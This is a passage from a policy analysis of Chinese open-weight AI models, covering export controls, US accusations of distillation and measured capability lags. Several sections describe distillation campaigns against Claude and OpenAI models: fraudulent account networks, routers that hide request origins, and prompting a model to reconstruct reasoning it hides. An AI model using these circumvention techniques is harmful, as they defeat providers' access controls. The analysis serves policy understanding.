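An open model prevents a monopoly over its own capabilities, but not over those of a stronger model that somebody keeps private. Anthropic, for example, offers its Mythos Preview model only to selected organizations for defensive security work, according to Ding and Anderson. DeepSeek's open models would end Anthropic's monopoly on those capabilities only if one of them matched Mythos, which depends on how fast followers catch up.

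Labs also have less reason to publish their models as they get closer to the frontier. Tiezhen Wang, who worked with Chinese labs for Hugging Face, described their earlier thinking in Differentiated Understanding's *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping*, an interview on a business podcast. Before DeepSeek's success, he said, executives tended to publish a model that was not very good and considered keeping a good one private. An ordinary model had no chance in the market if it was closed, but publishing it brought attention and helped the lab recruit researchers.

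DeepSeek convinced many of them that publishing a strong model could pay. But Wang also described a newer problem. A lab spends tens of millions of dollars on a model, and cloud companies earn money by running it without paying the lab. He said Moonshot responded with a non-commercial license for its Kimi models, and MiniMax followed with a more restrictive one. He expected a standard compromise to emerge within a year or two.

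Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without the weights, so users could not download the full version. Qwen had been the world's most popular family of open models, which makes this the clearest sign so far that a company can stop releasing the weights of its most advanced models while its older ones continue to circulate.

Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a company publishes a weakened version and keeps the original, it holds a small monopoly on the part it removed. There are good safety reasons for doing this. Still, offensive cyber ability is one of the capabilities that matter most for national power, and it seems to be among the first that Chinese labs have stopped releasing.

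Some Chinese developers still release their weights. Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after security reviews and warnings to organizations about flaws in their systems. In October a state-media account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed open-source releases and overseas licensing under China's new registration requirement, as IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reported. State media had an obvious interest in reassuring foreign users, but it is easy to check whether the models were published.

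### What Beijing and Washington have done

Beijing's signals seemed to conflict in July 2026. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported on 8 July, citing unnamed sources, that officials had discussed new export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Nine days later Xi told the World AI Conference that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading that line in isolation, because Xi also asked for "security and controllability" in the same speech. Chinese laws routinely require both development and security without settling which takes priority. Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

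On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published draft rules that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of technology exports that are banned or require a license. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the outright bans, which include models trained on China's "core data" and certain tools that generate malicious code to attack sensitive systems.

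The draft proposes licenses for advanced general models. According to *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels*, a Reuters report in The Standard, a model falls under the rules if its training took at least $10^{26}$ operations, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it places in the world's top ten in certain rankings of performance, use or efficiency, which the draft does not name.

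V3, the base of R1, would have fallen well below the first two thresholds. It took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, or 3% of the compute limit, and has about a third of the parameter limit. The ranking test could still have covered R1 because it performed so well for its size. The Chinese argument relies on cheap models that come close to the frontier, and the ranking test makes the rules more likely to apply to them.

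The permission a company needs would depend on how it makes such a model available abroad. The table follows the Ministry of Commerce's explanation, which IT之家 reproduced.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| The company sells access through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the rules |
| The company publishes it as open source | Automatic license |
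| The company runs it abroad on its own cloud | Automatic license may apply |
| The company installs it abroad in other ways | Ordinary license |
| The technology is already public | Outside the rules |

The draft requires a company to get permission before publishing a leading model, even if the ministry normally grants it. Because the license is automatic, the company should be able to publish almost as soon as it files the paperwork, so Chinese models can remain open. But a company needs no such permission to keep its model in China and sell access to it. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that the leadership preferred this arrangement and that the market was already moving toward it.

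On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal, but one part has applied since October. Companies must register certain transfers in advance, which Jincheng Tongda & Neal say include licensing model weights abroad. As Thorbecke writes in the newspaper column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Beijing isn't stopping the flow now but "is making clear that it can".

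The US government has mostly encouraged open weights at home. Brookings notes that the AI Action Plan supports open models, and Jin and colleagues mention a Department of Energy program to develop them for science. The leading American labs generally choose to publish smaller models and keep their best ones closed.

American officials have been more hostile to Chinese releases. Homeland Security News Wire described a months-long debate in Washington about whether to ban or restrict Chinese models. In July 2026 senior officials threatened to investigate and perhaps sanction Chinese companies for allegedly training on the outputs of American models. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied that it opposed using groundless pretexts to stigmatize Chinese companies. A ban could keep American businesses from openly using Qwen or DeepSeek, but it could not remove copies already downloaded and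 would do little to stop a hacker or a foreign army from using them.

### Whether dependence creates a new monopoly

Some critics think Chinese open models would themselves concentrate power. In *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift. It's a Trojan horse*, Raleigh (2026) warned of global dependency, censorship and Chinese leverage over the West. Di Dongsheng's plan gives this worry some basis, since he wanted China to gain a lasting advantage by winning the markets of third countries. Homeland Security News Wire made a similar point about the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026. It argued that an institution that can spread a resource can also ration it.

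The usual reply is that people can copy and change published weights. If Beijing quarreled with Tokyo, Rakuten would still have its model. A user who dislikes a model's answers on Chinese politics can train it to answer differently. Jin and colleagues found that outside developers' best fine-tuned models repeatedly matched or beat the official releases of the same size on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge.

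This is a good reply to the fear that China could switch off a model already in use. It is less convincing on censorship, because users have to notice a bias before they can remove it, and many people who used Rakuten's model presumably didn't know it came from DeepSeek. The advantage of modified models in Jin and colleagues' tests also narrowed as size increased, so outsiders improved most on the models furthest from the frontier.

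The reply does not help much with future models either. A country without a frontier lab can keep today's Qwen forever, but it cannot turn it into the next generation without the data, expertise and compute that don't come with the download. If Alibaba stops publishing its best models, that country must buy access, find another open supplier or fall behind. China's influence would come from deciding who gets the next model and when. China would have less influence than the owner of a closed model, who can also cut off the current one, and less still if several countries kept publishing strong models of their own.

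## How fast followers catch up, and what can stop them

Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, but OpenAI keeps its best weights and most of its methods private, so DeepSeek had to work without them. According to step 3 of the argument, followers reproduce each advance within months anyway. DeepSeek did so with R1. Whether the next follower can do the same depends on what it can learn from the leader, which the leader can partly control.

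### Why following costs less

A lab at the frontier doesn't know in advance whether an idea will work at all. Suppose it has 20 plausible approaches to a problem, and testing each one takes a large experiment. It thinks there is a 25% chance that exactly one approach works and a 75% chance that none does. If one works, the lab finds it after 10.5 experiments on average. If none works, it runs all 20 for nothing. Over many such problems, the number of experiments per success is

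$$\frac{0.25 \times 10.5 + 0.75 \times 20}{0.25} = 70.5$$

Once the lab has announced a working product, a follower knows that one of the 20 works and needs only 10.5 experiments on average. If papers or the product's behavior narrow the list to four, it needs 2.5. These numbers are invented, but in this example the news of a success alone accounts for most of what the follower saves.

The follower still has to pay for the final training run. But Epoch AI found that several labs use most of their research compute for experiments and other preparatory work, so avoiding dead ends can save a lot of compute.

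Followers can narrow the list legally by reading papers, using the product, and hiring people who know which ideas failed. They can also do it illegally. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a former Google engineer whom the Justice Department indicted in 2024 for allegedly stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

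### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models as a preview, and DeepSeek did the same.

| Date | Event | Days since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview called R1-Lite | 69 |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 | 84 |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 | 99 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 130 |

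R1-Lite solved 52.5% of a set of advanced mathematics problems and o1-preview solved 44.6%, according to The Diplomat, which added that OpenAI soon retook first place. DeepSeek's lag was therefore ten weeks between the two previews in mathematics, under seven weeks between the two full models, and a little over four months from o1-preview to R1. Any of these lags would satisfy step 3.

Release dates leave out some of the work on both sides. OpenAI presumably had a working model for some time before it released o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek had already published its method of comparing answers within a group that February. So DeepSeek needed longer than the 130 days between the two releases to develop what went into R1.

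When OpenAI announced o1-preview, it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach the model to reason at length before answering. It also said that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason, and did not explain how it scored the answers, which problems it used or what the training algorithm was.

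DeepSeek had to work out the training methods for itself, and Guo and colleagues described two attempts that failed. In one, they scored every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. It was hard to define a step or to tell whether one was correct, and the model being trained could learn to exploit flaws in the model that scored it. In the other, they had the model search through many partial solutions, as a chess program searches through moves, but text has far too many possible continuations. Both ideas had been popular guesses about how o1 worked, but simple checks on the final answer turned out to be enough.

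R1 was therefore a partial rediscovery. OpenAI had revealed that the goal was reachable and roughly what kind of training would reach it, and DeepSeek found a recipe. This is good evidence that secrecy about methods does not protect a lead for long when the recipe is simple and takes little compute to test. It is weaker evidence about advances that depend on a rarer idea or can be tested only with an enormous training run.

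### What distillation transfers

Distillation can be quicker than rediscovery. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Standard and based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In November 2024, researchers there described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and using another OpenAI model to translate them. They further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

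The teacher model can also grade the student's answers. This matters because R1's training method needs a reliable way to check answers, and a simple program can't measure the quality of, for example, a legal memo.

Guo and colleagues compared distillation with reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After long reinforcement learning, the model solved 47.0% of the problems on the 2024 AIME. When they instead trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had helped to generate, it solved 72.6%. For a model of this size, distillation worked better and took less compute. But they concluded that going beyond the current limits would probably still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

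The main limit on distillation is that it can bring a student model close to its teacher at low cost but doesn't produce the next leading model. The student learns mostly about the topics its developer asked the teacher about, and it needs a good base model to begin with. Reuters likewise noted that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power. The Jiao Tong researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

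### The accusations

In 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, Microsoft's security researchers observed people allegedly connected with the company extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security. After the release, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

It is unclear whether R1 itself depended on distillation. Mahmood, in written testimony to Congress, called R1 the product of a distillation attack and cited DeepSeek's own statement that it had used external data, though that data need not have come from OpenAI. During peer review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages that may contain AI-generated text. A researcher at Hugging Face told Gibney that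 he could not be certain, but that other labs' replications suggested the method worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. Distillation is therefore a poor explanation for the core of R1's training method, though it may have contributed elsewhere.

OpenAI repeated and extended its accusation on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and of using new methods to evade its defenses (Taipei Times, 2026). It also claimed that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically (The News, 2026). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

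Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of sending the company's Claude models more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Lab | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, uncensored questions rewritten to be safe for Chinese censors |
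| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use and coordination of software tools |

If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, Moonshot's would total 6.8 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is far too little to replace a model's initial training, but the later stages need much less data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller models. By that standard, the alleged Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns were large enough to matter, while DeepSeek's was fairly small.

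Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible. It relied on internet addresses and other data attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Its post describes this evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders mostly cannot check it. Anthropic competes with all three labs. It has long supported export controls and argued that the accusations justified them.

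That April, the US government also accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, Axios reported. In July it threatened sanctions after Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weights model whose performance set off a fall in American technology shares. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reported that the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's Fable model and Nvidia chips to build it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had an internal system for distilling American models on a large scale without detection. Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* reports that Kratsios also claimed the company had acquired servers with restricted chips and used additional computing power in Thailand.

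The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* cited an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, who found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That would be expected if Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's outputs, but a model can also pick up the name from conversations that other people have posted online. The analysis also can't show how Moonshot obtained any Claude outputs it used or how much they improved K3.

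*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who objected that Washington had offered no evidence, and some who pointed to K3's technical innovations. Moonshot attributed the gains to changes in the model's architecture. Both this and the US claim could be true, since a lab can improve its architecture before the main training run and use another lab's outputs after it.

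In September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA jointly advised American companies on how to defend against distillation. According to CyberScoop (2026), the agencies claimed that large-scale distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese AI companies' development strategy. Anthropic made new and larger accusations that month. It attributed more than 12.1 million requests over two weeks in July to DeepSeek, and more than 23 million between May and July to Moonshot, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

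Anthropic also alleged that both companies had secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. If so, anyone who tests those companies' online services may be partly testing Claude. Researchers can avoid the problem by running the published weights on their own computers.

### The Chinese replies

On 27 July, China's commerce ministry responded to the threats over K3. It rejected the accusations and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American startups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026, translated by Georgetown University's CSET).

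The ministry also complained that Washington had ignored the "extremely short interval" between the release of leading American and Chinese models. Presumably it meant that the Chinese labs had no time to copy the American models. But successful copying would also make the interval short. Anthropic claimed that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Short intervals are evidence that the lead is short, but they do little to explain why.

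The ministry's September reply, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), defended distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use. It accused Washington of double standards because American companies' reports disclose that they distill Chinese models. This is a fair point against anyone who objects to distillation itself, but Anthropic's post accepts the technique as legitimate and widely used. The two cases differ in whether the model's developer gave permission. DeepSeek's license for R1 explicitly allows distillation, while Anthropic's terms forbid what it accuses the Chinese labs of doing, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

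The ministry replied that such geographic restrictions are unfair terms that companies impose by abusing a strong market position. So the two sides disagree about both what the Chinese labs did and whether a company may decide who learns from its product. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, described the dispute as being over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

Chinese officials may have been a little more flexible in private. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, another version of the Reuters report, describes a July meeting in Chengdu. An American official said that Chinese regulators had defended distillation but were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property. The regulators made no concrete commitments.

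The September statement also complains that the United States is turning AI resources that should be open to all into the "exclusive preserve" of a few companies. Like Li Qiang's warning about an "exclusive game", this assumes that a few companies could keep AI to themselves.

### Closing the channels

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for distillation amounting to theft. American firms generally may not sell advanced technology to companies on the Entity List. By mid-October the government had not listed any of the Chinese open-model companies over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Sanctions could discourage distillation, but they would not remove what a student model has already learned.

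The American labs also have technical defenses. The Insider reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about copying attempts in April 2026. Anthropic now shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning by default, which gives anyone trying to copy the model less to train on. It also stops some users from altering earlier parts of a conversation, which can make a model reveal its reasoning. Accounts from restricted countries may be asked for proof of identity.

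These measures will probably reduce copying without ending it, because a company that serves millions of people will find it hard to screen out every competitor. Anthropic described one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Hiding a model's reasoning is also only a partial obstacle, because a distiller can show the model a finished answer and ask it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it.

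The surest defense is to keep the model private. Suppose the leader uses a new model internally for $w$ months before selling it, and a follower needs $c$ months to copy it once it can buy access. The follower's lag is then

$$T = w + c$$

If $c$ is three months and the leader sells the model at once, the lag is three months. If the leader waits nine months, the lag is a year, even though the follower is as quick as before. Anyone comparing release dates would still see a gap of three months. Better distillation can reduce $c$, but it can't affect the leader's wait, $w$.

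Step 3 therefore depends partly on a decision by the leader. Labs have good reasons to keep selling, because customers pay for the next round of training and a competitor may sell something similar if they don't. But they can sell a weaker model and keep a stronger one to themselves, and Anthropic already limits access to Mythos Preview. Followers could still rediscover the method behind the stronger model, but secrecy could keep them from learning that a working method exists, which was the most valuable piece of information in the example of the 20 approaches.

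Washington can also restrict computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers certain overseas data centers that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* quotes Kyle Chan, now of Brookings, as saying that measures against distillation are likely to be felt sooner. Those measures affect the later training behind intermediate releases, he said, while limits on computing affect the long initial runs that flagship models need.

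Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last, Moonshot's best model would be at least a year old, rather than six months, just before its successor appeared. This forecast is for an extreme case, and Moonshot may find other suppliers, but it shows that followers don't catch up at a fixed speed.

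### Following without overtaking

Anthropic argued that people had wrongly taken the rapid progress of Chinese labs as proof that export controls don't work. It said this progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but did not estimate how large a part.

If Anthropic is right, the evidence of distillation supports the claim that the American lead is short, because distillation is a fast and cheap way to close the gap. But it weakens the claim that Chinese labs could take the lead independently, because a lab that learns from Claude's answers has to wait for Anthropic to build the next Claude. A lab could use distillation to catch up and its own ideas to go further, and DeepSeek's work on R1 suggests that DeepSeek has such ideas. To go further, though, a lab would have to pay for the research that followers normally avoid.

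Some American hawks have accepted a large part of the Chinese argument. Nathan Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyère of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies wrote in Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025) that OpenAI's "first-mover, exquisite innovation approach" would fail against China, and that DeepSeek's distillation had proved it. They wanted the United States to concentrate on spreading its technology instead of inventing first. But they still thought one country could dominate AI, and they feared that China would do so by getting the whole world to use its systems, which is roughly what Di Dongsheng hoped for.

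American politicians often compare the AI competition to the space race, as chairman John Moolenaar did when he opened a hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). The comparison suits the Chinese argument, because the United States started as the follower, twice caught up within months, and then overtook the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States launched its own less than four months later. The first Soviet cosmonaut orbited the Earth in April 1961, and an American did so ten months later. In 1969 the United States landed a crew on the Moon, which the Soviet Union never did.

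But the follower in that race was the richer country, while Chinese labs have less computing power than the American labs they are chasing. The United States also built its rockets without access to Soviet ones, so Moscow could not have slowed the American program by cutting off access, as an AI lab might by stopping rivals from sending questions to its models. And launching a satellite didn't help Soviet engineers design the next rocket, whereas AI labs already use their models to help build better ones.

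## How far Chinese models trail, by each measure

According to step 4 of the argument, any lead in AI is narrow and temporary. Several organizations have measured how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, and most of their results for 2025 and 2026 are between four and eight months. Estimates by Chinese experts run from two months to two years. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things.

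### Months, points and unseen tasks

A lag in months compares equal scores on different dates. If a new Chinese model scores 150 on some test and American models passed 150 seven months ago, the lag is seven months. A gap in points compares different scores on the same date. If the best American model now scores 158, the gap is eight points. When American scores rise at a steady $v$ points a year, a gap of $G$ points corresponds to a lag in months of

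$$L = \frac{12\,G}{v}$$

Epoch AI found that the top score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a gain of eight points takes about seven months. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year, a rate at which the same gain would take 16 months. As with effective compute, faster progress shortens the lag in months even when the gap in points stays the same.

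A lag in months also describes the past, because it is the age of the American model that the best Chinese model has matched. Chinese labs may need more or less time to match today's best American model. If an American lab makes a big jump, the gap in points widens at once, but the lag in months doesn't immediately grow. It starts to reflect the jump only if Chinese labs take unusually long to match it.

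Both measures depend on which test is used. Developers can tune their models to do well on the kinds of questions in a public benchmark (a standard set of test problems), or let the answers end up in the training data. Some testers therefore keep their tasks private. A gap on private tasks is better evidence of how models differ on unfamiliar problems.

### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model's score and found the last date when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time between those two dates. With data up to December 2025, it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag came just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

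At the end of that period, the lag was longer than average. No Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier, in April 2025.

Over the same three years, every model at the top of the index was American. "Temporary" in step 4 could mean that Chinese labs eventually match any given American model, which the index supports, at least for models released before 2025. It could also mean that the United States stops being ahead, which had not happened on this index by December 2025 because American labs kept releasing better models.

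Epoch AI has also compared open models with the best models of any kind. Its first study found that open models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. A newer study found a lag of four months and an average gap of eight points from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

These figures seem inconsistent with a seven-month lag for Chinese models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. One likely reason for the difference is that the figures for open models include American ones. Meta's Llama models were often the best open models in 2023 and 2024, so the open lag in those years was partly a lag between two American companies.

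The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. In the 2026 study, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous because the open model only has to be not clearly worse. If Epoch AI had required the open model to score higher, the average lag would have been six months. Dividing the eight-point gap by 14 points a year gives nearly seven months.

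Epoch AI gave two reasons why even its own estimate may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and closed labs do not always release their best models.

### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested Chinese models since 2025, and its tests include private tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Two months later, CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

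The most detailed comparison concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) ran it on nine benchmarks in five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for exams. It assigns every model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and every task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the chance of success is

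$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

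CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had placed V4 Pro level with two American models that were two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them based on the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on one public test to check that it was running the model properly.

The next Chinese model CAISI assessed at length was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June. The report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), includes results for both Chinese models and for leading American ones. Some of these results are below, in percent.

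| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | Yes | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 39.3 | 32 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
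| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | No | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

All four models score near the maximum in mathematics, so that test barely distinguishes them. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and never published, the American models score nearly twice as high as the Chinese ones. The gap is about as large on CTF-Archive, which is public, so Chinese labs tuning their models to public tests probably doesn't fully explain the differences. Both tests are hard and require a model to work through a long problem with software tools. Secrecy and difficulty probably each explain part of the pattern, but five tests are too few to tell how much.

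CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and that of Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which was older still. So DeepSeek's and Z.ai's own results both implied a lag of about two months or less, while independent tests found a lag three or four times as long.

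CAISI belongs to the department that runs the chip export controls, so it has an interest in finding a longer lag, which makes the controls look more successful. But it also said that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model in the world when it was released, and a foreign agency found similar lags in cyber.

The Chinese models do better if price counts. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare them. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. In September 2025, CAISI had found DeepSeek behind on cost as well.

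### Short and long cyber tasks

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models trail closed ones in cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, each the most likely candidate for best open model at its release. AISI found them four to seven months behind the best closed models. Its earlier internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

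Researchers ran two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a single flaw in a program or breaking a piece of encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier.

The other kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish on its own. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. On this range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best American model for cyber work even when it was new.

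Long tasks can magnify a small difference in reliability. Suppose one model completes each step with a probability of 98% and another with 95%. On a test of single steps they look almost equal. But the chance of completing all 32 steps in a row is

$$0.98^{32} \approx 52\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95^{32} \approx 19\%$$

Real attacks are less uniform than this, and GLM-5.2 tended to get stuck at a particular stage. AISI could not tell whether it got stuck because of weak hacking skills or weak planning. AISI also considered the ranges weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it had fewer ranges.

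The researchers probably underestimated the open models slightly, since they made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. They also declined to extrapolate. The four-to-seven-month figure describes how long open models took to match the performance reached before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded.

Some of the coverage left out this caution. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* quoted a technology executive who said that "what took 10 months now takes four" and that there would soon be no gap. He compared the top of the old range with the bottom of the new one, but the two ranges overlap. Even if they did not, two measurements would be a poor basis for predicting the future gap.

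### Release dates

All these studies date a model from its release, because outsiders seldom know when the developer finished it. OpenAI, for example, released o3 on 16 April 2025, almost four months after announcing it. If the announced version was as good as the released one, using release dates understates OpenAI's lead by that much.

CAISI tested Mythos Preview despite its limited release, but outsiders cannot test a model that a lab keeps entirely to itself.

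Chinese labs also hold back some of what they build, as Moonshot did with the cyber functions of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But if American labs wait longer on average between finishing a model and releasing it, release dates understate the lag. The lags above are best read as lags between released products.

### What Chinese developers and experts say

Some of the gloomier assessments come from Chinese developers. In December 2025, DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 acknowledged that closed models had been improving faster than open ones and that the gap appeared to be widening. The following month, leading Chinese AI researchers met in Beijing at AGI-Next, where Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of Z.ai, warned that the gap with the United States might be growing. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, gave at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading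 American labs within three to five years.

These remarks are somewhat credible because the speakers were speaking unfavorably of their own industry, though a lab that wants more chips may also benefit from saying it is behind. Epoch AI's scores for late 2025 support the remarks.

The one to two years that Liang mentioned to his investors is longer than almost any lag measured since 2023. He may have been thinking of models that American labs had not yet released, or forecasting how long DeepSeek would take to catch up using the chips it had.

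Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, is at the other end. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October, he said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the measurements. The longest lag since 2023 in Epoch AI's data was 14 months, so Zhang seems to have overstated both how far behind China was and how close it is now. The same article quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, who found Chinese models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and in using tools. Yu's description fits CAISI's results much better than Zhang's does.

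### Gaps in percent

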